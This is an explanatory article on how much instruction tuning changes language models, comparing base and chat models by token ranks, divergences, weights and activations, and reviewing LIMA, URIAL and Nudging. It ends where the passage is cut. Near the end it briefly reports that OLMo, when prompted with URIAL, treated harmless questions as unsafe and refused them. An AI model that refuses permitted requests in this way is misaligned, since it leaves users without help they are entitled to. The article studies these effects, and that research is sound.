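# Measuring how much instruction tuning changes a language model: tokens, weights and activations

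## What is compared, and what a small change could mean

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Some researchers argue that it changes the model little, because the tuned model mostly picks the same words as the original, has nearly the same weights and computes similar activations. Others object that a small measured difference can still mean a large change in what the model does.

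A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts well on trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and program code. The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. According to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a base model typically responds to a question by repeating it, making up further questions, adding background, or giving an answer in a form that people do not find useful.

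### From base model to chat model

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI made its Tülu 3 models by putting Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through a now-common sequence of training stages. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect requests, pair each with a written answer, and adjust the weights to make the answer's tokens more probable. The Tülu 3 team used about 939,000 prompts for this.

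The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. The team chose direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO also keeps a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage as a reference, and a setting called β controls how far the model may drift from that copy, as Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) explains. Some of the closeness that researchers later measure between the model before and after tuning is therefore deliberate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method with the same goal, trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher.

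The last stage is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers to tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checks them, and only correct answers earn a reward. This stage produces the finished chat model.

The measured change depends on which two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) a researcher compares. Comparing the base model with the SFT model isolates the effect of imitating written answers. Comparing the SFT model with the preference-tuned model isolates the effect of preferences, and comparing the base model with the finished chat model measures the combined effect. Studies sometimes mix these comparisons. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models, of which one matched a base model with an RLHF chat model and two matched a base model with an SFT model.

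The labels can also mislead. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that officially belongs to the base model but deliberately includes instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare for tuning. Treating Olmo 3 Base as untouched by instruction data will therefore underestimate how much such data changed the finished model. According to the model card *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT version of its sister model, Olmo 3 Think, so the difference between base and Instruct SFT includes two rounds of fine-tuning. The released version of SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face, is a weighted average of a blend of preference-tuned checkpoints (90 per cent) and a checkpoint from before SFT (10 per cent), made to recover performance on long texts. Part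 of the distance between that model and its SFT checkpoint therefore comes from averaging rather than training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim that tuning changes little got its name, the superficial alignment hypothesis, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *LIMA*. They propose that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment, their word for tuning, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They therefore predicted that if tuning mostly teaches a style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

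"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this idea by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples totalling about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 750 came from community forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the rest were written or selected by hand. The answers were kept uniform in style and the requests varied. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference tuning. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of commercial systems as they were in April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Bard's in 58 per cent, and DaVinci003's in 65 per cent. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF.

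Those percentages include ties, and other results were weaker. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In 6 of 10 live conversations, it stopped following the request within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent. Zhou and colleagues count this in favour of the hypothesis, since so little data could hardly have taught the model to converse from nothing. That is a fair reading, but it also means that a small amount of training changed the model's behaviour a lot. The experiment measured how much data tuning needs and how people rate the result, but not how much the model itself changed. The selected checkpoint had seen each of the 1,000 examples between five and ten times, which could in principle have changed the model substantially.

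The hypothesis also uses terms that have no precise definition, including "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They restate the hypothesis in terms of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. Because these terms are imprecise, supporters have defended the hypothesis on quite different grounds, arguing that tuning needs few examples, that it needs to change few weights, or that a good prompt can replace it. Critics have taken the hypothesis to imply that performance should stop improving after very little tuning, and have shown that on many tasks it keeps improving.

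### Probabilities, weights and activations

Researchers can measure how much instruction tuning changes a model's next-token probabilities, its weights, or its activations, which are the vectors the model computes at each layer for each token. The weights and the text determine the activations, and the activations at the last position determine the probabilities. A change that is small at one of these stages may not be small at the next.

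For probabilities the usual measure is the KL divergence. If P is the chat model's distribution over the next token and Q the base model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, that the base model gives "The" a probability of 0.99 and "Thank" 0.01, and that the chat model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.01), or about 1.7 bits. Both models still rank "The" first, so a researcher who looks only at the top choice will find no change here, although a user who samples answers will see "Thank" forty times as often. The order of the two distributions matters as well: with P and Q swapped, the result is about 0.66 bits.

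Comparing weights starts with the weight difference Δθ, which is the tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from. The weights are stored in matrices, and a common measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a weight matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has a norm of 5. If tuning changes the rows to (3.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 4.4), the difference has rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) and a norm of 0.5, a tenth of the original norm.

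The size of a change doesn't describe its shape, which is partly captured by matrix rank. A matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and any matrix can be broken into independent directions, each with a stretch factor called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In the example, the second row is twice the first, so the difference has rank 1, with singular values 0.5 and 0. It multiplies the input (1, 2) by 0.5 and sends the input (2, −1) to zero, so the tuning changes the output for the first input but not for the second. A different change, with rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4), has the same norm of 0.5, but its singular values are 0.4 and 0.3, so it has rank 2 and affects every nonzero input. It changes only two of the four entries, whereas the rank-1 change alters all four, so a low-rank change need not be sparse.

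In real models, rounding alone makes almost every singular value slightly different from zero, so researchers ask how many directions account for most of the change. A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 has rank 3, but its first direction accounts for 99 per cent of the squared norm, so for practical purposes it acts in one direction.

Activations are harder to summarize in one number, because each token has a separate vector at every layer. Some methods compare the vectors themselves, and others test what a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict from them.

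### Small compared with what?

A norm of 0.5 or a divergence of 1.7 bits means little on its own. Pretraining is one natural point of comparison, and tuning can be compared with it in days or tokens, though neither measures how far the weights moved. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and about 9 days for SFT, DPO and RL, so tuning took roughly a sixth of the total time. But those 9 days include trial runs, evaluations and cluster failures, and the team later continued the RL run for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Tuning can look much smaller when measured in tokens. Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens and ran SFT on about 8 billion, less than a tenth of one per cent. Between those stages, it trained the model on another 140 billion tokens of reasoning data. If those count as tuning, tuning's share grows almost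 twentyfold.

A stricter comparison is with an unrelated change of the same size. A researcher can add random numbers to the base model's weights, scaled so that their norm equals that of Δθ. If the random change leaves the answers intact and the tuning transforms them, the effect of tuning comes mainly from the direction of the change rather than its size. Token choices need a similar comparison, because two neighbouring checkpoints from pretraining will also disagree on some tokens. The best control is often another tuned model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 labelled examples of one judgment to otherwise identical fine-tuning data to separate the effect of those examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

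The yardstick that matters most to users is behaviour. Lambert and colleagues scored the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion weights after each stage:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

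DPO nearly tripled the win rate in chat and left factual recall unchanged, roughly as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. The gain of 11 points in mathematics after SFT fits the hypothesis less well, but it could reflect better mathematics, better formatting or both. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores in their comparison of models arose because a model did not follow the answer format that the test required.

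### Describing a difference and intervening on it

KL divergence, norms, ranks and probes describe how much two checkpoints differ, but they don't show which differences cause a particular behaviour. Two models with billions of weights differ in many places at once, and most of those differences may have nothing to do with the behaviour. To find out which ones do, a researcher has to intervene by changing one part of a model, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the answers change.

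Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and also probed the same models' activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. Tuning lowered the sensitivity of those answers by 0.34 on average. Sensitivity measures how well a judge tells two classes apart, regardless of any bias toward one answer. This suggests that the tuned models still hold the information and fail to use it, but the results don't show where the failure occurs.

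Laubrock used two interventions to locate the change. In model stitching, he joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. In activation patching, he replaced one model's activations at one layer and chosen tokens with those of the other model. For the two models with a checkpoint from every stage, the drop occurred during SFT, and stitching traced it to weights in the early layers. Patching showed that from the middle layers onward, the change was carried by activations at the tokens of the question, which follows the text, and not by those at the tokens of the text itself. Laubrock considers this largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as far as the representation of the text is concerned. He adds that the change is not superficial in the sense of affecting only the final steps of processing, and that tuning can also improve answers, as it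 did for several base models that had misjudged the truth of negated statements.

If transplanting part of one checkpoint into another carries a behaviour across, that is good evidence about where the behaviour is located. A transplant that breaks the model is much harder to interpret, because the combined model was never trained as a whole and its parts may simply be incompatible.

### Why the evidence comes from open models

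Subtracting weights or replacing activations requires the model's files. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet return its text and at most some of its probabilities, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Commercial developers may tune longer and on different data, and researchers can only infer whether the findings apply to their systems.

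Even open weights don't always allow a direct before-and-after comparison. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba published the chat model Qwen 3 32B without its base model. Training data is released even less often. Lambert and colleagues found in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had public tuning data.

A few model families also include checkpoints from the stages in between. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for Olmo 3 and the older OLMo 2, and SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion weights. In the autumn of 2026, all of these were free to download without an access request. The base model for Tülu 3 is Llama 3.1, which Meta publishes separately. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds thousands of intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2. For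 SmolLM3, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* has a checkpoint from each step after pretraining, including the blend of preference-tuned models from before the final averaging. The Olmo 3 release also contains RL-Zero models, which were trained with RLVR directly from the base model, so researchers can compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning alone.

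## Comparing the two models' next-token predictions

The most direct way to compare a base model with its chat model is to give both the same text and check whether they predict the same next token. Lin and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the predictions usually match. Later papers applied the same method to newer models and other kinds of training, and their results make the original finding harder to interpret.

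### Computing a base rank

The chat model first answers a prompt q by greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at every step, which produces the tokens o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on. At each position t, the researchers give the base model the prompt and the answer so far, q + o₁ … oₜ₋₁, and sort its possible next tokens by probability. The base rank of the chat model's token oₜ is its place in this list. They then append oₜ to the text, even if the base model preferred a different token, and repeat the comparison at the next position.

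Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the chat model answers "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." At the first position, the base model's input is only the question. It might rank a line break or the start of another question highest and "Great" fortieth, so the position counts as shifted. By the last word, the input also includes "Great question! The capital of Australia is", so the base model will very probably rank "Canberra" first, and the position counts as unshifted.

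### Where the 2023 models differed

Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 prompts from nine existing datasets. For Llama-2-7b and its RLHF chat model, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted on average, and 92.2 per cent had a base rank of 3 or better. The other 7.8 per cent were shifted, slightly more than the 5 to 7 per cent that the same paper gives for three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights. The pairs were Llama-2 and its chat model, Llama-2 and Vicuna, and Mistral and Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct are SFT models.

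The tokens that shifted most often were similar in all three pairs. Many open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great") or introduce a list ("Here", "including", "1"). Others express qualifications or refusals ("However", "cannot", "sorry", "apolog"), and "Rem", the first part of "Remember", introduces closing advice. Words that carry facts mostly did not shift. In one answer that the paper prints in full, the key word "Chihuahua" and the details about the breed's weight and length are mainly at unshifted positions.

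The two models' predictions also became more similar as the answer went on. At each position, Lin and colleagues tracked the KL divergence, the base rank, and the probability that the base model gave to the chat model's token. The average base rank fell below 5 soon after the fifth token, and that probability came close to 1 towards the end. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) applied the same cut-off of rank 3 to larger models, up to Llama-2-70b, and found that the base model was uncertain at most of the shifted positions.

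Lin and colleagues concluded from these results that tuning mainly teaches the model an assistant's language style, and that the knowledge in its answers comes mostly from the base model.

### What a rank hides

Base rank records the order of the tokens and discards their probabilities. Take a position where only three tokens are possible. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the chat model gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. As with "The" and "Thank" in the earlier example, both models put the same token first, so the position counts as unshifted. The KL divergence from chat to base is nevertheless

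0.90 · ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.37 nats,

which is about 0.53 bits. (Natural logarithms give the result in nats, logarithms to base 2 in bits.) Over several tokens, such differences add up quickly. If ten positions like this one follow each other, the chat model takes the top token at all ten in about 35 per cent of its answers, and the base model in about 0.1 per cent. The base rank of the top token is 1 at every one of them.

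Ranks can also make a small change look large. Suppose the base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and tuning swaps the first and last values. The chat model's most likely token now has base rank 4, so the position counts as shifted, although the divergence is only about 0.002 bits and no user would notice the change.

The measured amount of change also depends on the choice of cut-off. In the same Llama-2-7b data, tuning altered 22.3 per cent of positions if every change of top token counts, but 7.8 per cent if only tokens the base model ranked below third count. Lin and colleagues justify the looser cut-off by noting that a token in second or third place is still likely to come up when the base model samples. This holds where the base model is undecided, but not where it strongly favours one token. If it gives its first choice a probability of 0.99, the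 token in second place comes up at most once in a hundred samples. A chat model that picks this second token every time has changed a great deal, yet the position counts only as marginal.

### Reinforcement learning changes fewer predictions than SFT

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the distributions themselves instead of ranks. The team used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average M:

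JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

The JS divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Unlike KL divergence, it does not depend on which model comes first, and it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. The team needed a measure that stays finite because it mostly compared distributions after removing the least probable tokens, as its sampling procedure does. Repeating the measurement with estimates of the full distributions gave similar results. In the three-token example above, the JS divergence is about 0.103 nats, just over the team's 0.1 threshold for calling a position high-divergence.

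The main experiment compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models that other researchers had trained from it by RLVR. One of them, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets an update raise a token's probability further and has no penalty for drifting from the base model. The team had each tuned model answer the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and computed the next-token distributions of the tuned model and the base model at every position of those answers.

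The divergence was near zero at more than 98 per cent of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent under DAPO. DAPO lacks the drift penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, so the penalty can't fully explain the agreement.

These measurements also show that base rank can miss large changes in a model's predictions. At the high-divergence positions, the tuned model's top token was also the base model's top token about 30 per cent of the time. It was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80 per cent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL. The test of Lin and colleagues would therefore classify fewer than one in five of these large changes as shifted for DAPO, and fewer than one in ten for SimpleRL. It would miss the rest because reinforcement learning mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the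 base model.

The number of changed positions also does not measure how large the changes are. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with two different limits on how far an update can raise a token's probability. The looser limit changed the distribution at more positions, but its largest divergences were smaller than those under the tighter limit.

The pattern along the answer partly matches the earlier finding. Average divergence was highest near the beginning and fell through the middle, but it rose modestly near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Lin and colleagues averaged by token number, and answers of different lengths end at different numbers, so such a rise could easily be missing from their curves. The averages also don't show how much divergence varied within individual answers, where high values occurred sporadically throughout the text.

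*Sparse but Critical* gives reason to be wary of lists of shifted words. Common function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations were frequent at high-divergence positions, while numerals and operators dominated the low-divergence ones. But "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions because it is so common, and the two models barely differed at the great majority of its occurrences. Whether tuning had changed a prediction depended on the token's place in the argument and was hard to tell from the token itself.

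When the team applied the same measurement to a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with SFT, they found many more high-divergence positions and higher divergence across the whole answer. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so every token it learns to prefer already had some probability. The written answers used for SFT, however, can contain tokens the model would hardly ever have produced.

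In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) report the same contrast in terms of base rank. They turned programming problems into reasoning exercises in ordinary prose and trained models on them with either SFT or GRPO. After SFT, 78.9 per cent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 per cent were shifted. After GRPO, 95.1 per cent were unshifted and 0.2 per cent were shifted.

The three models that the paper calls "base" (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights) had apparently all been tuned already, so the percentages measure the effect of one more round of training. The paper does not specify which of the three the token figures describe. The two training runs also differed in more than the algorithm. SFT used about 114,000 examples, half of them general mathematics, while GRPO ran for 190 steps on a smaller set of prompts and included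 a small penalty for drift.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the shifted words. Under SFT they found many words from the wording of tasks, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", and under GRPO they found words such as "count", "sum" and "operation". They take this as a sign that SFT teaches the model the style of the training data, while GRPO adjusts its reasoning. The evidence for that is thin, because only 0.2 per cent of positions shifted under GRPO, which leaves few cases, and words for counting and adding are common in any set of mathematical answers.

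### Comparison with training that adds knowledge

Much of any text is easy to predict, so an agreement of 77.7 per cent is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds. After "Chihu", almost the only plausible continuation is "ahua", and two competent models will agree on it even if they have no training in common. In the Qwen team's data, too, the base model was already confident at most of the positions where the team's models agreed. A fair test would compare the 77.7 per cent with the agreement between two unrelated models on the same answers, or would count only the positions where the base model was uncertain.

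Instruction tuning can also be compared with training meant to add knowledge. If such training changed base ranks no more than instruction tuning does, a small share of shifted tokens would not be evidence that tuning adds only style. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured base ranks after this kind of training, though for a different purpose. (*The Imitation Game* has the same first author.) They continued the pretraining of several base models on medical or mathematical text, either updating all the weights or using their own method, ADEPT, which duplicates a few layers that matter little for general ability and trains only the copies. They then computed base ranks on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

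| Training | Unshifted (%) | Marginal (%) | Shifted (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF chat model, Llama-2-7b | 77.7 | 14.5 | 7.8 | Lin and colleagues |
| SFT on reasoning exercises | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 | Zhang and colleagues, *The Imitation Game* |
| GRPO on reasoning exercises | 95.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | Zhang and colleagues, *The Imitation Game* |
| Medical text, all weights | 75.6 | 18.8 | 5.6 | Zhang and colleagues, *ADEPT* |
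| Medical text, ADEPT | 88.8 | 9.0 | 2.2 | Zhang and colleagues, *ADEPT* |
| Mathematical text, all weights | 85.5 | 10.2 | 4.4 | Zhang and colleagues, *ADEPT* |
| Mathematical text, ADEPT | 91.5 | 7.3 | 1.2 | Zhang and colleagues, *ADEPT* |

The models and test texts differ from paper to paper, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Still, ordinary continued pretraining on medical text shifted 5.6 per cent of tokens, within the 5 to 7 per cent range that Lin and colleagues found for instruction tuning. Training meant solely to teach a subject can evidently shift about as many tokens as instruction tuning does.

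The ADEPT method shifted even fewer tokens. Those it shifted most were largely medical terms, including "prescription", "diagnosis", "tumor" and "therapy", and in the mathematical version they included "theorem" and "equation". Base rank can therefore detect changes in content. This supports Lin and colleagues, because it shows that the method can produce lists other than the greetings and hedges they found.

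After ordinary continued pretraining on a large medical corpus, medical words did not stand out among the most shifted tokens. Those tokens included some with no visible connection to medicine, such as "CIF", "Registered", "median" and a marker that closes a turn of conversation. The absence of medical words after instruction tuning therefore doesn't show that the tuning taught no facts. A larger share of shifted tokens didn't go with more learning either. ADEPT shifted a smaller share than the version with all weights updated, but scored higher on all four base models and all three medical tests in the paper.

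Which words stand out also depends on how researchers sort them. Lin and colleagues highlight the tokens that shift frequently. This favours words of style, even if many of the shifted positions hold content, because a greeting or "However" can recur in hundreds of answers while "Chihuahua" may occur in one. The *ADEPT* word lists emphasise the tokens with the largest improvement in rank, which gives a rare technical term a much better chance of appearing. To tell which kind of word tuning affects more, one would need to know what share of the content words in the answers shifted, and the same for discourse markers.

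### The borrowed prefix

The procedure also has a weakness that no choice of cut-off can fix. At every position, the base model receives a prefix that the chat model wrote. In the invented example, the chat model has already written most of a full-sentence answer before "Canberra", so the base model only has to supply the city's name. The test therefore measures how well the base model can continue a good answer, not whether it would have given one.

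A base model generating its own text would soon diverge from the chat model's. If the two models agreed on the top token at 77.7 per cent of positions and the disagreements fell at random, a base model decoding greedily would have about an 8 per cent chance of reproducing the chat model's text for ten tokens in a row. The disagreements actually cluster at the start, so the base model will tend to diverge even earlier. The agreement recorded at later positions doesn't show what the base model would write, because it would never reach those prefixes. A base model can therefore agree with its chat model at more than three quarters of positions and still respond to a question by repeating it, as Lin and colleagues describe.

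The decline along the answer could mean that tuning changed mainly the openings. It could also result from the borrowed prefix. Tuning may have changed predictions everywhere, but a longer stretch of the chat model's text shows the base model more clearly what kind of document it is continuing, until it behaves like a chat model for the length of that document. The curve would fall in either case. Testing with prefixes that neither model wrote, such as answers by people, would help to separate the two explanations. *Sparse but Critical* has the same limitation in its divergence measurements, since it evaluates both models on text that the tuned model produced. The team describes this text as a reference path and asks how the base model would have to adapt to follow it.

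Lin and colleagues treat the effect of the prefix as a finding in its own right. They note that the base model can complete an answer fluently once it has the words "Thank you for asking! The", and they built a prompting method, URIAL, on that observation. Facts that a base model supplies after a few borrowed words must already have been in the model, since its weights never changed. This is good evidence for the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis that concerns where knowledge comes from, at least for the kind of question they asked. It doesn't establish that tuning changed the model only a little, and the borrowed prefix makes the change look smaller than a user would find it.

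### Why few tokens need not mean only style

A small share of shifted tokens also doesn't show that only style has changed, because some tokens matter much more than others. Inserting "not" into a fifty-token answer changes about 2 per cent of the tokens but can reverse the advice. Several of the tokens that Lin and colleagues found to shift most often can also change an answer this much. When "sorry" or "cannot" replaces the first word of a helpful reply, the model refuses a request that it would otherwise have met. The rest of the refusal may be entirely unshifted, because the base model can predict how an answer continues after "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Lin and colleagues class such tokens, along with disclaimers, as a matter of style and safety. That label is defensible, but whether a system refuses is one of the main things its developers want to control.

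Even a token with no meaning of its own can determine what follows. For example, an answer that starts with "Here" often goes on to give a list, which has several items where a sentence might have given only one. The extra items count as agreement between the models because they are at unshifted positions, even though the answer would not include them without the shifted "Here".

In mathematics, the share of changed tokens is a poor guide to the change in performance. In *Sparse but Critical*, SimpleRL left more than 98 per cent of positions nearly unchanged, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 8 to about 25 per cent. With DAPO it rose to about 45 per cent. In *The Imitation Game*, SFT raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score from 64.2 to 65.0, while GRPO, which shifted far fewer tokens by that paper's measure, raised it to 69.0.

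## Changing prompts or a few tokens to make a base model answer like a chat model

If tuning matters only at the few positions where a chat model differs from its base model, then the base model should answer like a chat model when something else supplies the right tokens there. Researchers have tried this without changing the base model's weights, using a fixed prompt, words from a smaller tuned model, and hand-written rules. These experiments can test whether a few changes are enough to produce a behaviour, which counting shifted tokens cannot do.

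### A fixed prompt instead of tuning

After their token comparison, Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, a 1,011-token text that goes before every request. It opens with a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama-2's chat model, that describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant. Three sample questions with answers follow. One asks about renewable energy, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and one asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style by responding in a friendly way, using numbered points where they suit the question, and ending with a short summary. The answer about the friend comforts the user, names the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. The user's request comes after these examples, and the base model continues the document from there.

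GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 prompts that try to elicit something harmful. The base Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with only a template marking where the answer should start. URIAL raised this to 4.33, close to the chat model's 4.47. With URIAL, the two stronger base models scored higher than their tuned versions. Mistral-7b scored 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-Instruct, and Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 against 4.67 for its chat model.

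Sample answers in a plain style helped much less, raising Llama-2-7b's score only to 3.18. That fits the idea that style is what the base model lacks. But clarity and engagement are partly matters of style, so a prompt that demonstrates them has an advantage in the scoring. Lin and colleagues also say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

### Where the prompt falls short

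Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark that asks a question and then a follow-up, and has GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10. These are some of their results, with the official chat version of each model for comparison:

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, chat | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, chat |
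|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the chat model on first answers only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which were in the original evaluation. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the URIAL score hardly changed, while the chat model's rose by about 1.6 points. The scores don't show whether this is because tuning contributed more in the newer model or because the newer base model had abilities that this prompt did not bring out.

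The follow-up answers are weak partly because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues added examples with two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the chat model. Adding more single-exchange examples improved first answers, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30 of them. Searching for the most helpful extra examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81. But the search used MT-Bench to choose the examples, and on AlpacaEval 2 the same prompt raised the win rate only from 7.3 to 8.2 per cent.

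An official chat model is trained on far more data than a prompt can hold, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT using the same examples. On first answers, the two methods did equally well for Mistral-7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. On follow-ups, changing the weights through SFT worked clearly better than prompting for both models, even though the examples contained no follow-ups.

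Part of URIAL's success came from how the model picked its tokens. Lin and colleagues penalized tokens that had already occurred, then always took the most probable token. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, against 7.00 with URIAL. The untuned model's score depended heavily on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, while the chat model's hardly did. Tuning had made the answers less sensitive to random sampling, a change that does not always show up in base rank.

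### Words from a small tuned model

Unlike a fixed prompt, Nudging, the method of Fei and colleagues, can react to what happens in the middle of an answer. It relies on base models tending to be uncertain where their chat versions differ from them. The large base model writes the answer until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other models. A small tuned model then supplies the next word, and the base model continues from there. Each time, the small model also writes a few tokens ahead, and if it ends the answer within them, the answer ends there.

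Fei and colleagues ran 11 tests of mathematics, common sense, symbol manipulation and general knowledge, without sample answers in the prompt. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

| Large base model | Alone | Small tuned model alone | Nudging | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 33.8 | 42.5 (7b) | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 12.4 | 55.7 (2b) | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7b | 28.9 | 31.3 (1b) | 40.8 | 39.2 |

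In most cases, only about a tenth of the tokens came from the small model. The base models' own scores don't measure their abilities well here. Gemma-2-27b did far worse than a tuned model less than a tenth of its size, probably because it often failed to answer the question at all. Much of the gain must therefore come from getting the base model to attempt the task.

The clearest case is a task that asks for the last letters of several words in a row. The base model, Gemma-2-27b, solved 6.7 per cent of these problems and the small tuned model 4.7 per cent, but together they solved 86 per cent, more than the large chat model's 82 per cent. The small model's words probably started a step-by-step procedure that the base model then carried out correctly. The small model is unlikely to have supplied the solutions itself, since it almost never found them on its own.

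On other tasks, the small helper model may have contributed some of the reasoning. It solved 63.8 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems alone, against 74.6 per cent for the combination, and its words are used exactly where the base model is unsure. But Fei and colleagues found that a larger helper improved results only a little, while a larger base model improved them a lot. A helper from another family also worked. With words from Llama-2-7b-chat, Gemma-2-27b solved 65.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems, although the helper alone solved only 25.5 per cent.

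The Nudging paper also ran the URIAL prompt on the same 11 tests. URIAL scored about 10 points lower than Nudging with Llama-2 and Gemma-2, and almost 25 points lower with OLMo, which treated harmless questions as unsafe and refused to answer them. On open-ended requests the two methods scored about the same. A general demonstration of style thus seems to help a lot in ordinary conversation, but less in tasks where the model has to choose the right procedure as it writes.

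### Adding the difference between two small models

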